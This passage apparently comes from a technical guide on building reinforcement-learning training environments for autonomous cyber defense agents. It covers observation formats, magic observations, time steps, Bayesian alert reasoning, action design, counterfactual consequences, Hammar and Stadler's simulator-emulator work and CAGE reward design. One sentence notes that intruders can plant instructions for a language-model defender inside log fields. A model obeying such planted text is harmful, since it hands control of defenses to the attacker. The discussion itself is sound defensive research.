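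The engineer now has to turn the records into something an agent can use. *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* (Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues, 2024) describes a clear way to do this in its simulator, Cyberwheel. Each attacker action produces a basic alert with the source, the target, the services involved and the technique. The alert then passes through simulated detectors, which may drop it, distort it or add false alarms. The output becomes the observation. In the matching emulator, a converter turns real logs into an observation vector, so the same agent can be tested there.

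A fixed vector is the simplest format. Du and Kiekintveld give their defender the same few fields for every host: the number of alerts since the last check, whether a decoy is active, whether the host is reachable, whether a trap has fired, and the times of exploit attempts and decoy contacts. With, say, five numbers per host, the payroll company's 40 workstations and one server would need a vector of 205 numbers. Standard learning algorithms train quickly on input of this size. But if the company buys another workstation, the vector has no place for it. The policy may also have to learn the same thing separately for each workstation, because each one occupies a different position in the vector.

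A graph solves both problems because the policy applies the same learned calculation to every node, whatever their number or order. Each host is a node with its own features, and each connection is an edge. *ACDZero* (2026) uses graphs in CAGE 4 because that challenge generates a different network layout for each episode, which changes the size of the observation. A graph can also represent the processes on one machine, with an edge from parent to child. If Word starts PowerShell, the graph records that link, whereas a vector of event counts would only show one Word process and one PowerShell process. However, using a graph makes the model slower and more complicated, and a process graph keeps growing unless the designer removes old nodes.

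Text is the format closest to what an analyst reads. A language model can take log lines directly, including command lines, file names and user names, so the designer doesn't have to guess which details will matter. But a busy network produces far more text than a model can read at every step. Each decision is also slower and more expensive, and an intruder can plant instructions for the model in the fields they control.

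The smallest version of the payroll company's environment has two hosts and a scripted attacker, so a vector observation is enough. A graph suits the full network better, because staff add and replace machines every month. Text makes most sense for investigating a few suspicious hosts, where there is time to read it and the important detail may be one nobody expected.

### Magic observations and lost evidence

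A simulator holds the full state of its network, so a designer can easily give the agent information that no sensor could report. Participants in the workshop that led to Hicks and colleagues' paper called these "magic" observations. A typical one is a field showing whether a host is compromised. An agent given this field learns the simple and very effective policy of restoring the host whenever the field is 1.

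On the real network, a detector would most likely fill the field. If it fires in 5% of clean minutes on each workstation, the payroll company's 40 workstations will produce about two false "compromised" flags a minute, and the policy will restore a healthy machine each time. This problem could not be predicted from the training scores, because the field was never wrong in training.

Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, worked out the observation rules of CAGE 2 from its documentation, source code and experiments. In their model, an exploit may go undetected, but the defender always detects a scan, and the Analyse action always correctly shows whether the attacker controls a host. In a real network, scans can go unnoticed, and examining a host would sometimes give the wrong answer because memory snapshots can contain errors.

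One way to find such fields is to write down, for each one, the sensor that would supply it:

| Field | Source on a real network | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts on this host in the last minute | Intrusion detection system | Usable |
| Host answers requests | Availability monitor | Usable |
| Injected code in memory | Memory snapshot | Usable with a delay of minutes and some errors |
| Time since the host last sent a log | Log collector | Usable |
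| Host is compromised | None | Magic |
| Attacker's next target | None | Magic |

The opposite mistake is to throw away evidence that a defender would have. If an observation has only one alert bit per host, a single alert during the nightly backup looks the same to the agent as 40 alerts after Word started PowerShell. An analyst would easily tell them apart by the count, the time and the process names. The observations given to the cross-site scripting agent in the review by McFadden and colleagues also merged distinct situations.

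Hicks and colleagues warn, however, that irrelevant features can give an attacker more ways to manipulate the agent, and that highly variable features make learning harder. One way to check the choice of features is to show an analyst some observations exactly as the agent receives them and ask for a decision. If the analyst keeps asking for something that the sensors collect but the observation omits, it should probably be added.

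### Cutting continuous activity into time steps

Computers run hundreds of processes at once and packets arrive at irregular times, but a reinforcement-learning agent acts in steps. Designers usually choose a fixed interval and combine everything that arrives during it into one observation. Du and Kiekintveld use five-second intervals and 100 steps per episode, so an episode lasts about eight minutes.

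The length of a time step affects what the agent can learn. With ten-minute steps, an intruder could steal a password, reach the server and start copying the database within a single step, and the agent would see none of the evidence until the copying had started. With one-second steps, nearly every observation would be empty, and the agent would have to connect events thousands of steps apart.

The interval also changes the meaning of the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its weight after 69 steps, which is over an hour if steps last a minute but less than six minutes if they last five seconds. An engineer who shortens the step from a minute to five seconds has to raise γ to about 0.9992 to keep the same horizon. Otherwise the agent will give much less weight to an attack that takes an hour to develop.

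Alternatively, the environment can start a new step whenever an event such as an alert occurs. This avoids empty steps, but the time between steps varies, so the observation should include the time elapsed and the discount should depend on it. An agent that steps only on alerts could never act when there are no alerts, so it also needs a timer. Hicks and colleagues point to one environment, R3ACE, that works in continuous time, but so far only on a very small problem.

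Simulator designers also have to decide who moves first within a step. In CAGE 2, as Le and Stadler describe, the defender acts before the attacker. A defender trained this way may depend on moving first, which it can't always do against a real intruder. Randomizing the order at each step and comparing the scores with those under the fixed order would show how much the policy relies on moving first.

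### What an alert is worth

The following example shows how much a defender can conclude from its observations. A workstation has a 1% chance of being compromised. Its detector fires in any given minute with probability 0.6 if the workstation is compromised and 0.05 if it is clean. After one alert, Bayes' rule gives the probability of compromise as

$$P(\text{compromised} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.6}{0.01 \times 0.6 + 0.99 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.0060}{0.0555} \approx 10.8\%$$

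The detector is twelve times as likely to fire on a compromised workstation as on a clean one, but a workstation that triggers an alert is still probably clean because clean workstations are so much more common.

Each further alert multiplies the odds by 12 (0.6 divided by 0.05). The probability rises to 59.3% after two alerts in a row and 94.6% after three. A quiet minute multiplies the odds by 0.42 (0.4 divided by 0.95), so one at the start lowers the probability from 1% to 0.42%. A quiet minute is weaker evidence than an alert because the detector misses a compromised workstation in 40% of minutes.

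These figures assume that false alarms are independent from one minute to the next. That assumption doesn't hold for the backup jobs and health checks that Du and Kiekintveld describe, because a backup that sets off the detector at 02:00 will probably set it off again at 02:01.

Suppose the detector still fires in 5% of clean minutes overall, but a false alarm is followed by another with probability 0.6. A second alert is then equally likely on a clean workstation and a compromised one, so it is not evidence either way. If false alarms repeat with probability 0.8, a second alert is evidence that the workstation is clean, because long runs of alerts are more typical of backups than of the intruder.

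| Alerts in a row | Independent false alarms | False alarms repeat with probability 0.6 | With probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 59.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 94.6% | 10.8% | 6.4% |

The difference is large enough to change what the defender should do. In the earlier example with a restore penalty of 5, restoring was worthwhile above a probability of about 27%. A defender that assumes independence will restore after the second alert, when the real probability may still be 10.8%. A defender trained in an environment that generates false alarms independently learns this mistake, even if the overall false-alarm rate is right. The engineer can easily measure the rate of repeats from clean telemetry by counting how often an alert in one minute is followed by another in the next.

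The same caution applies to combining alerts from several detectors. Two tools that read the same log may raise false alarms together, so alerts from both are weaker evidence of an attack than alerts from a log monitor and a network sensor.

### Remedies for partial observability

The example also shows why the current observation isn't enough. A defender that receives only this minute's alert can't tell the first alert from the third, so it has to treat a 10.8% risk and a 94.6% risk the same way.

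Many published systems have this weakness. McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers and found clear problems with partial observability in 20 and lesser ones in another 20, or 60.6% in total. Eight of these 40 papers acknowledged the problem but didn't fix it. The other 26 papers in the review either dealt with it or had a task where it didn't arise, so the failure rate among papers that faced the problem may be higher than 60.6%.

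Frame stacking is the simplest remedy. The environment appends the last few observations to the current one, so an agent with a three-minute window can distinguish one alert from three. Stacking enlarges the input, to 520 bits for ten of CAGE 2's 52-bit observations. The agent also can't see anything older than the window. With five-second steps, a password theft an hour ago is 720 steps back, far outside any practical window.

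A recurrent network doesn't need a fixed window because it keeps a list of numbers, which it updates with each observation and uses to choose an action. Training determines what the numbers retain. A transformer, the design behind language models, can do a similar job by looking back over a long history. Du and Kiekintveld use recurrent memory to infer from recent observations and actions whether the attacker is a type that withdraws at any sign of a decoy or a type that carries on. Their model also separates changes caused by the defender from those caused by ordinary users. It cut losses by about half compared with two standard methods, and both the attacker model and the separation contributed. Learned memory is hard to inspect, so an engineer can't easily tell whether the policy has retained a record of the theft or has only become more cautious in general.

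The remaining option is to calculate the belief explicitly, as in the alert example but for the whole network. At each step the defender updates the probability of every possible state:

$$b_t(s') = \eta \, O(o_t \mid s', a_{t-1}) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a_{t-1}) \, b_{t-1}(s)$$

The sum predicts how the state may have changed since the last step, *O* weights each possible state by how well it fits the new observation, and η scales the results so that they add up to 1.

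The prediction step keeps the probability of compromise from falling so low during quiet periods that it responds too slowly to new alerts. If a workstation's status could never change, an hour without alerts would lower the probability so far that it would take 23 consecutive alerts to bring it back above 50%. If a clean workstation has a 0.1% chance of being compromised each minute, the probability settles at about 0.07% instead, and three alerts are enough.

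A full calculation of the beliefs is impossible for any realistic network. Le and Stadler estimate that CAGE 2 has around 10³⁹ states. They use a particle filter, which keeps a limited set of guesses about the true state, uses the model to predict how each one changes, and favours those that fit the new observation. A policy trained on these beliefs outperformed CARDIFF, the top method on the CAGE 2 leaderboard, and needed fewer training episodes.

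That is good evidence that explicit beliefs help when the model is right. But the researchers could read the rules of CAGE 2 in its source code, and its attacker follows a fixed strategy. On a real network, the defender has to estimate both the attacker's behaviour and the detectors' error rates from telemetry. If it wrongly assumes that false alarms are independent, its belief will be overconfident, like the 94.6% in the example. A recurrent policy doesn't state these assumptions explicitly, but it still learns them from its training environment.

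## Defining the actions and computing their consequences

An environment needs a list of actions the defender can take and a rule for what each one changes. Writing the list mostly requires care. The rule is harder to write because telemetry records only what followed from the actions someone took.

### Choosing the actions

Seven actions would cover most of what the payroll company's defender might do:

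| Action | What it does | When it can fail | How to undo it | What the agent sees afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Changes nothing | Never | Nothing to undo | New alerts, if any |
| Analyse | Copies and examines a host's memory | The host is unreachable | Nothing to undo | Findings after about ten minutes, with some errors |
| Remove | Ends suspicious processes | The intruder has full control of the host | Restart the processes | Alerts stop or continue |
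| Restore | Reinstalls the host from a clean copy | The copy is missing or also infected | Impossible: recent work and evidence are gone | The host goes silent, then sends fresh logs |
| Isolate | Cuts the host off from the network | The switch doesn't apply the change | Reconnect the host | Traffic from the host stops |
| Block | Drops traffic from an address | The traffic takes another route | Delete the rule | A count of dropped connections |
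| Place a decoy | Starts a fake service | The host already uses that port | Stop the service | An alert when someone connects |

The number of entries depends on how finely the designer divides these actions. The six kinds of action in CAGE 2 expand to 145 entries. The same scheme on the payroll company's 41 machines would give 453 entries, and each new workstation would add 11. The agent has to try each entry many times to learn its value.

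One remedy is to have the policy choose an operation and then a host. For the payroll company, that means 13 outputs for the operation and 41 for the host, 54 in total instead of 453. But the choice of host has to depend on the operation, because the best machine to restore is rarely the best place for a decoy.

Very coarse actions cause the opposite problem. If the only response is "contain the incident", the designer has already decided whether that means isolating the workstation or reinstalling it, and the agent can't learn which is better. Hicks and colleagues warn that broad categories, such as those in D3FEND (MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques), can remove decisions the agent needs to make and distort cause and effect. They suggest matching the level of detail to the human operator's job and checking it against real practice.

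A simple way to check that an action is realistic is to write down the command that would carry it out. Blocking an address, for example, takes one firewall rule. An action called "evict the attacker" has no corresponding command, so it is the action equivalent of a magic observation.

### Impossible, slow and failed actions

Some actions make no sense in the current situation, such as restoring a host that is already being restored. The environment can mask these actions by setting their probability to zero before the agent chooses. Hicks and colleagues recommend this because the agent otherwise wastes training time on them.

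The action mask must depend only on what the defender knows. In CAGE 2, Remove fails once the attacker has root control of a host. If the environment hid Remove on exactly those hosts, the agent could tell from its available actions where the attacker had root control. Remove therefore has to stay available even on hosts where it will fail.

Actions also take time. In CAGE 4, a Restore takes five steps and a Remove takes three, and according to the *cage challenge 4* documentation, an agent can't cancel an action it has chosen. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator silently discards any order sent to a busy agent but still deducts one point for a discarded Restore. The official observation doesn't include whether the agent is busy.

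The two leading public defender agents avoid this problem because their own code reads the busy flag from the simulator. When Rice and colleagues switched that check off for one of them, H-MARL, its loss per episode rose by 146 points from its usual level of about 130. The simulator carried out the same actions at every step, so the entire difference came from penalties for orders that had no effect. An environment can prevent this by showing the agent how many steps remain in its current action and masking every choice except waiting until it finishes.

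Valid actions can fail too. According to *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the CAGE 2 simulator makes some actions fail at random, including an occasional Restore, to imitate the emulator. An agent trained without failures has no reason to check whether an action worked.

The agent needs to see the effects of its actions. Isolating a workstation may also cut off its logs, and missing logs are otherwise a sign of intrusion. The observation should therefore list the agent's recent actions, so that the agent can tell a host it disconnected from one whose logs an intruder stopped.

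Whether an action can be undone affects how readily the agent should use it. If the environment has no action for reconnecting a host, isolating one on a false alarm at minute five keeps an employee offline for the rest of the episode, and the agent will learn to isolate hosts too rarely. If hosts reconnect automatically after one step, it will isolate them too often.

### What a recording leaves out

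Suppose the payroll company has a complete recording of one intrusion:

| Minute | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| 0 | An employee opens an attachment, and Word starts PowerShell |
| 4 | The workstation raises an alert |
| 12 | The intruder steals an administrator's password |
| 18 | The intruder logs in to the payroll server from the workstation |
| 24 | The intruder starts copying the database |
| 30 | An analyst isolates the workstation, and the copying stops |
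| 35 | The analyst resets the administrator's password |

An agent training on this recording chooses to isolate the workstation at minute 5. That might have ended the intrusion, or the intruder might have sent the same attachment to three other employees and carried on from another machine. The recording doesn't show which would have happened, because the intruder still had the first workstation and had no need to use a second.

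Waiting longer than the analyst did is just as much of a problem. If the agent hasn't isolated the workstation by minute 40, the environment needs ten minutes of intruder activity that never took place. The recording directly shows the consequences only for a defender that does what the analyst did.

The four main ways to supply the missing consequences are replaying the recording under an assumption, learning offline from many logged decisions, fitting a simulator to measurements, and running an emulated network.

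### Replaying the recording under an assumption

The engineer first marks every event that depended on the workstation's network connection and every event that was a reaction to the analyst. When the agent isolates the workstation, the environment deletes all later marked events and replays the rest. If the agent acts at minute 5, the password theft, the login, the copying and the analyst's response disappear, and the company loses nothing.

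This approach needs no virtual machines and runs very quickly, but it assumes that isolation always works. Isolating earlier always deletes at least as much of the attack, so the earliest isolation always looks best for stopping the intruder. Only the penalty for false alarms discourages early isolation. The problem usually shows up as a policy that isolates on the first alert in almost every recording.

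A better environment states its assumption about how the intruder responds when a workstation is isolated, and varies it. For example, the intruder could return through another workstation 20 minutes later, with a probability of 10% in one set of runs and 50% in another. If the best policy differs between the two sets, the recorded telemetry isn't enough to choose a policy.

Replay works well for actions that barely affect the intruder. If the agent only decides when to call an analyst, the recorded events up to the call are still accurate.

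### Learning offline from logged decisions

A company with many past incidents can use the differences between its analysts' decisions. Each log entry needs the observation at the time, the action the analyst took and the outcome. For a single decision, engineers can then estimate the value of a new policy π by reweighting the logged results:

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid o_i)}{\beta(a_i \mid o_i)}\, r_i$$

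Here β(*a* | *o*) is the probability that an analyst who saw observation *o* took action *a*. The fraction gives more weight to incidents in which the analyst took an action that the new policy would take more often than analysts do.

Suppose the logs contain 1,000 incidents with one alert by minute 5. Analysts isolated the workstation immediately in 10 of them and kept watching in the other 990. For a policy that always isolates, the 990 have a weight of zero and each of the 10 has a weight of 100, so the policy's estimated value depends on only those 10 incidents.

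If no analyst ever isolated the host at minute 5, β is zero for that action and the logs contain no outcome to reweight. Adding more incidents handled the same way would not help.

A neural network will still produce a value for the missing action. Suppose the true value of isolating is −3 and that of watching is −1, but the network estimates +5 for isolating. Q-learning picks the action with the highest estimate, so the policy isolates. The +5 also raises the estimated value of every earlier step that leads there. In a live environment, the agent would try isolating, get a poor result and correct the estimate, but offline it can't try the action, so the error stays.

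Offline methods usually penalise actions that are rare in the logs. This keeps the policy close to what the analysts did, so it can learn the better of their responses but can't discover one they never tried.

The analysts may also have had information that the logs lack. In those 10 early isolations, for example, the employee may have phoned to report a strange attachment. The intrusions would then have been unusually obvious, and the logged results would make early isolation look better than it would be after an ordinary alert. Companies can reduce this problem by recording the reasons for decisions and by choosing at random between two acceptable responses in low-risk cases.

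The uncertainty is much worse for sequences of decisions because the weights multiply. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the analysts to take each of the 100 actions logged in an incident, that incident gets a weight of about 13,800.

### Fitted simulators and emulated networks

To fit a simulator, the engineer chooses a small set of states, such as "workstation compromised" and "server compromised", and uses measurements to estimate the probability of moving between them. The agent then trains in the simulator, where a step takes milliseconds.

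The simulator can predict the effect of isolating the workstation at minute 5 only if its builder has data on early isolation. Suppose the engineer stages the attack 20 times, isolates the workstation at minute 5 each time and stops the intruder in 18. The estimated success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Reinforcement learning tends to make errors in such estimates worse, because the agent favours actions whose success the simulator overestimates. The typical symptom is a policy that does much better in the simulator than outside it.

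The most direct way to find an action's consequences is to carry it out in an emulated network. The engineer copies the workstation and server as virtual machines, scripts the attacker and the users, has the agent isolate the virtual workstation at minute 5, and observes what the software does next.

The main drawback is the time training takes. At 30 seconds per step, a run as long as those of Bates and colleagues would take about 2.4 years. The typical failure is that the attacker follows its script whatever the defender does. If the script has no second workstation, early isolation will appear to work perfectly here too.

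| Approach | Answer to "what if the agent isolates at minute 5?" | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Whatever the engineer assumes | Marking the events | Isolation always works |
| Offline learning | The average result of similar logged cases, if there are any | Many incidents with logged decisions | Invented values for untried actions |
| Fitted simulator | A probability estimated from measurements | Collecting the measurements | The agent exploits errors in the model |
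| Emulation | The result of an actual run | Minutes or hours per run | The scripted attacker doesn't adapt |

### Hammar and Stadler's combination of the two

Emulation and a fitted simulator complement each other, because the emulated network can supply measurements for actions that nobody has tried in a real incident. Hammar and Stadler (2022), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, used this combination at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Their method has five steps:

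1. **Build a virtual copy of the target system.** They used software containers to emulate 31 components, including a public gateway, application servers with known vulnerabilities and an intrusion detection system called Snort. They also limited the speed of the virtual links and made the external ones lose 0.1% of packets.
2. **Run normal use and attacks.** Emulated clients used the web, file-transfer and login services. Three scripted attackers broke in at random times. The novice scanned ports and guessed passwords, which sets off many alerts, while the expert used a quieter scan and attacks that need no guessing.
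3. **Estimate the alert distributions.** Every 30 seconds, the system counted severe alerts, warnings and login attempts. Hammar and Stadler collected 21,000 of these intervals, or 175 hours, and worked out how often each count occurred with and without an intrusion.
4. **Train in the simulator.** At each step, the simulator draws alert counts from the distribution that matches the hidden state. The defender updates its belief, chooses an action and receives a reward. Each training run had 10,000 episodes.
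5. **Test in the emulation.** The learned policy reads real logs from the containers, and its actions run real commands there.

The simulated clients don't have to do anything, because the measured alert counts already include the false alarms that client traffic causes. This is a large part of why the simulator is fast.

At each step, the defender either continues or "stops", which means taking the next defensive action on a fixed list. The actions, in order, are revoking user certificates (the digital credentials that let users log in), dropping traffic from addresses that Snort has flagged, and blocking the gateway, which also cuts off every client. In the model, it takes one stop to defeat the novice attacker, two for the intermediate and three for the expert.

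The hidden state is just whether an intrusion is under way. An intrusion starts with probability 0.01 at each step, so on average after 50 minutes. Against the novice, the rewards are:

| | No intrusion | Intrusion under way |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | +1 | −9 |
| Stop | 0 | +12.5 |

Problems of this kind are called optimal stopping problems. They have a long history in statistics and finance, for example in deciding when to sell an asset.

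### Why the best policy is a threshold

The defender can't see the state, but it can calculate *b*, the probability that an intrusion is under way, from the alerts so far. Only two states are possible before the episode ends, so *b* summarises everything the defender knows about the state.

The expected reward for stopping against the novice is 12.5*b*, which is a straight line. The value of continuing is the immediate reward, 1 − 10*b*, plus the value of making the best choices later. As a function of *b*, the value of continuing is convex (straight or bending upwards), because a defender told which of two beliefs was correct could do at least as well on average as it could with a belief in between.

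A straight line minus a convex curve is positive on at most one unbroken range of beliefs, so stopping is best on a single range. That range includes *b* = 1, because delaying when an intrusion is certain costs 9 points and brings no benefit. The best policy is therefore to stop whenever *b* is at or above some threshold α\*:

$$\pi^*(b) = \text{stop} \iff b \ge \alpha^*$$

The rewards also limit how high the threshold can be. Suppose the defender could learn the truth by waiting one more step. Waiting would cost 9 points if the intrusion were real. If it were not, stopping now would give up 112.5 points on average, made up of 100 steps of normal service and 12.5 for stopping the eventual intrusion. Even then, stopping would be better when

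$$9b > 112.5\,(1-b), \quad \text{or} \quad b > 0.926$$

A real defender learns less than this from one more step, so it gains less by waiting and its threshold is at most about 93%. Hammar and Stadler settled on 75% when they tuned an older single-threshold method. With a 75% threshold and the beliefs from the earlier alert example, the defender would act on the third alert in a row.

When the defender has several actions, each has its own threshold, lowest for the first action and highest for the last. The defender might therefore revoke certificates on moderate suspicion but block the gateway only when it is nearly sure. This result also requires that a larger alert count is always at least as strong evidence of an intrusion as a smaller one. The condition fails if, for example, a nightly backup sets off more alerts than any attacker does.

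Because the policy is a few thresholds, the training algorithm has very little to learn. Their algorithm, T-SPSA, nudges all the thresholds up or down at random, runs one episode with those changes and another with the opposite changes, and moves the thresholds towards the better result. If θ contains the threshold settings, Δ the random directions (each +1 or −1), *c* the size of the nudge and *J* the total reward of an episode, the estimated slope for setting *i* is

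$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{J(\theta + c\Delta) - J(\theta - c\Delta)}{2c\,\Delta_i}$$

### What the stopping experiments found

The learned policies stopped almost all intrusions and rarely acted before one began. They did much better than both Snort's own blocking rules and a rule that acts on any alert. T-SPSA learned much faster than PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, although both got close to the best possible score within an hour.

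Performance in the emulation was slightly worse than in the simulator. The small gap is encouraging, but each check used only five emulated episodes, against 500 simulated ones. One training run took about four hours in the simulator, and testing in the emulation took another 12 hours.

The policies also had some advantages that a real defender would lack. Hammar and Stadler trained a separate policy for each attacker and tested it against that same attacker. This matters especially for the two quieter attackers, whose alert counts mostly overlapped with those of normal traffic. The simulator draws each interval's alerts independently, so it leaves out the runs of repeated false alarms that can mislead a defender.

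The defender's observations come from measurements, but the rule that one, two or three stops defeat an attacker is an assumption. The emulation tests this rule only against three scripted attackers. Hammar and Stadler acknowledge that the attackers don't adapt and that the defender learns when to act but not which action to take.

Hammar and Stadler's follow-up, *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023), replaced the fixed attacker with one that chooses when to start an intrusion and when to abandon it, turning the problem into a game. The attacker sees everything, including the defender's alerts. The defender has seven actions in a fixed order, from revoking certificates to blocking the gateway.

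The attacker and defender take turns finding a best response to the other's average past behaviour, until neither can gain much by changing. The defender's best response is again a set of thresholds on its belief. The attacker's best response is to start when the defender is unlikely to act and withdraw when the defender is likely to act.

This time they used 23,000 measured intervals. They also checked the condition on alert counts, and almost all of the roughly 72 million comparisons between pairs of counts satisfied it. Because some did not, the threshold result holds only approximately for the measured data.

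As the attacker learned, the fixed rules did worse while the learned defender improved. Intrusions lasted two steps on average against the learned defender and three against Snort's rules. The learned defender blocked more of the attacker's traffic than Snort, but it also blocked slightly more client traffic. The attacker chose only the timing of its intrusions, and its commands came at random from a fixed list, so it could not respond to isolation by moving to another machine.

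### The CSLE platform

*CSLE* (Hammar, 2026), presented at the MLSys conference in May 2026, turned the method into an open-source platform, the Cyber Security Learning Environment. The platform includes 15 ready-made digital twins (its term for emulated copies), more than 50 simulated scenarios and 34 reinforcement-learning algorithms. Defender actions run as system commands that, for example, isolate a server, redirect traffic or start a decoy.

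CSLE adds a feedback loop to the five steps. If a policy does badly in the twin, the engineer collects more measurements, refits the simulator and trains again. The engineer does the same when the real system changes, for example after a software update.

Hammar tested the platform on four tasks: blocking network traffic, moving servers between network zones, deciding when to recover compromised copies of a service, and deciding how many copies to run. He treated some of these both as problems with a fixed attacker and as games, which gave six problems in total. In all six, the learned policies scored almost as well in the twin as in the simulator. Overall, they did much better than two fixed strategies, a 75% belief threshold and a rule that responds to Snort alerts. Moving servers between zones was by far the slowest task to learn, and its training curves in Hammar's conference talk run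 to about 100 hours.

That task goes beyond the earlier stopping problems, because the defender chooses what to do on each server. But the supplement, *The Cyber Security Learning Environment (CSLE)* (2026), shows that the simulator relies on the strong assumption that any defensive action on a server removes the attacker and makes the attacker lose track of that server. In practice, an intruder who has stolen a password for the server could log back in. This is another form of the assumption that isolation always works.

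Hammar also gives a bound on how much an inaccurate simulator can matter. Let α be the largest total difference between the simulator's and the real system's transition probabilities for any state and actions, β the largest possible reward or penalty in one step, and γ the discount factor. The predicted and actual values of any pair of defender and attacker policies then differ by at most

$$\frac{\alpha\gamma\beta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

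With γ = 0.99, β = 10 and a very small error of α = 0.01, the bound is 990. Policy scores must lie between −1,000 and 1,000 with these numbers, so the bound guarantees very little.

In the traffic-blocking twin, the attacker had a 0.01 probability of breaking in at each step. Hammar trained policies in simulators that used other probabilities, then tested them in the twin. The simulators' predictions of performance were noticeably wrong, but the policies did only slightly worse. This suggests that a simulator can be accurate enough for training policies even if it predicts their performance poorly. However, the experiment varied only the break-in probability and did not test a wrong assumption about what an action does.

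For safety reasons, Hammar did not test the policies on a production system, so the small gap between the simulator and the twin is evidence only about two systems he built.

### Simulators and emulators with a shared interface

Most platforms don't have both halves. Of the 19 that Hammar compared, only five had a simulator and an emulator. Three other projects, NASimEmu, CyGIL and Cyberwheel, also let an agent move between the two, but they connect them in different ways:

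| Platform | Developer | Where the simulator comes from | How it connects to the emulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSLE | KTH, Sweden | Models with alert distributions fitted to emulator measurements | Trained policies run in the emulator, and new measurements update the simulator |
| NASimEmu | Czech Technical University | Written by hand | Both use one interface, which allows checks of simulated attacks against emulated ones |
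| CyGIL | Canada's defence department | Generated automatically from the emulator | Agents train in the generated simulator |
| Cyberwheel | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | Written by hand, with simulated detectors | A converter turns real logs into the simulator's observation format |

Hammar's comparison lists CyGIL as having no simulator, but it cites the 2021 version, which is older than the generated simulator.

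With a shared interface, the same action names and observation format work in both the simulator and the emulator, so a trained policy can run in the emulator without changes. Hicks and colleagues cite NASimEmu and Cyberwheel as good practice, NASimEmu because it checks its simulated attacks and Cyberwheel because it imitates real monitoring tools.

A shared interface doesn't guarantee that an action has the same effect in the simulator and the emulator. "Isolate" might take effect immediately in the simulator, while the emulated switch takes 40 seconds to apply the change and leaves existing connections open. The agent would send the same command and receive observations in the same format, but an intruder already copying the database could continue for longer in the emulator.

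The engineer can find such differences by running the same sequence of actions in the simulator and the emulator and comparing the results. For the payroll company, the engineer could isolate the workstation at minutes 5, 15 and 30, with 20 emulated runs for each, and count how often the intruder reaches the server. If isolation at minute 5 stops the intruder in 90% of simulated runs but only 10 of 20 emulated runs, the simulator's isolation rule needs correcting before any more training. The sequences should include actions that the trained policy uses often, because training pushes the agent towards actions whose benefits the simulator overstates.

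## Setting the reward: catching intruders without breaking the system

Isolating a workstation may stop an intruder but also stops an employee from working. A simulator can compute both effects, but the agent receives a single reward at each step, so the designer has to decide how much lost work equals one compromised machine.

### Measuring disruption

The environment can only charge for disruption that it counts. Four quantities cover most of it:

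| Quantity | How to measure it | Example for the payroll company |
|---|---|---|
| Lost user time | Minutes in which an employee (in training, a user agent) tries to work and can't | Isolating a workstation for 30 minutes loses half an hour |
| Service downtime | Minutes in which a server doesn't answer requests | A 99.5% target allows 12 minutes in a 40-hour week |
| Processor load | Share of a machine's capacity that a defensive action takes up | A memory capture takes 10% of the server's capacity |
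| Recovery time | Time from the action until the host works normally again | A restore takes 45 minutes |

The same action can disrupt far more work on one machine than on another. A 45-minute restore of a workstation loses 45 minutes of one person's work. The same restore of the payroll server loses up to 30 hours of work if all 40 employees need it, and uses up nearly four weeks of the server's downtime allowance. Hours of lost work are a convenient common unit, provided the environment includes user agents.

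### The weighted sum

Most designers give each quantity a weight and add them up. Iannucci and Abdelwahed, in *A Probabilistic Approach to Autonomic Security Management*, score each response by its duration *T*, its cost *C* and its impact *I* on normal operation, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$R = -w_T \frac{T}{T_{max}} - w_C \frac{C}{C_{max}} - w_I I$$

Dividing by the largest duration and the largest cost puts all three on the same scale. The table gives some of their values, with the penalty that follows if each weight is one third:

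| Action | Seconds | Cost | Impact | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a network connection | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| Block an address | 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| Reboot | 60 | 6 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Quarantine the host | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Back up the host | 3,600 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| Update the software | 600 | 300 | 0.1 | 0.42 |
| Manual repair | 3,600 | 200 | 0 | 0.56 |

The slowest action sets the scale for the time penalty. Because a manual repair takes an hour, the 59-second difference between a block and a reboot changes the penalty by only 0.005. If the designer added an action that takes a day, every existing time penalty would shrink by a factor of 24, and the best policy could change even though the existing actions work as before.

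*An Intrusion Response System utilizing Deep Q-Networks and System Partitions* (Cardellini, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) bases its reward only on time and cost, with an added penalty of 2 for any action that leaves the system's state unchanged. The penalty is meant to discourage actions that can't run, but it would also punish watching in environments where the defender can choose to watch. Masking impossible actions avoids this problem.

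The best-known weighted sum is the reward in CAGE 2, which Kiely and colleagues give as

$$R = -0.1\,(h - 1) - s - x - 10\,m$$

Here *h* is the number of ordinary hosts and *s* the number of servers on which the attacker has root control. The defender can never clear User0, so the formula subtracts one host. The value of *x* is 1 if the defender used Restore in that step, and *m* is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. A perfect episode scores zero.

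The reward subtracts one point for Restore, its only penalty for a defensive action. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) explains this penalty as a stand-in for disruption to operations. But it is the same for an office workstation as for the server that runs the factory, and Remove and decoys carry no penalty.

Bates and colleagues point out other questionable equivalences. A compromised operational server incurs a penalty of 1 per step, the same as any other server, although the attacker is then one action away from the disruption that carries a 10-point penalty. The penalty for a compromised ordinary host in the operational subnet is 0.1, the same as for a workstation two firewalls away. One Restore incurs the same penalty as leaving a workstation compromised for ten steps, which pushes the agent to restore servers and neglect the workstations that the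 attacker has to cross first.

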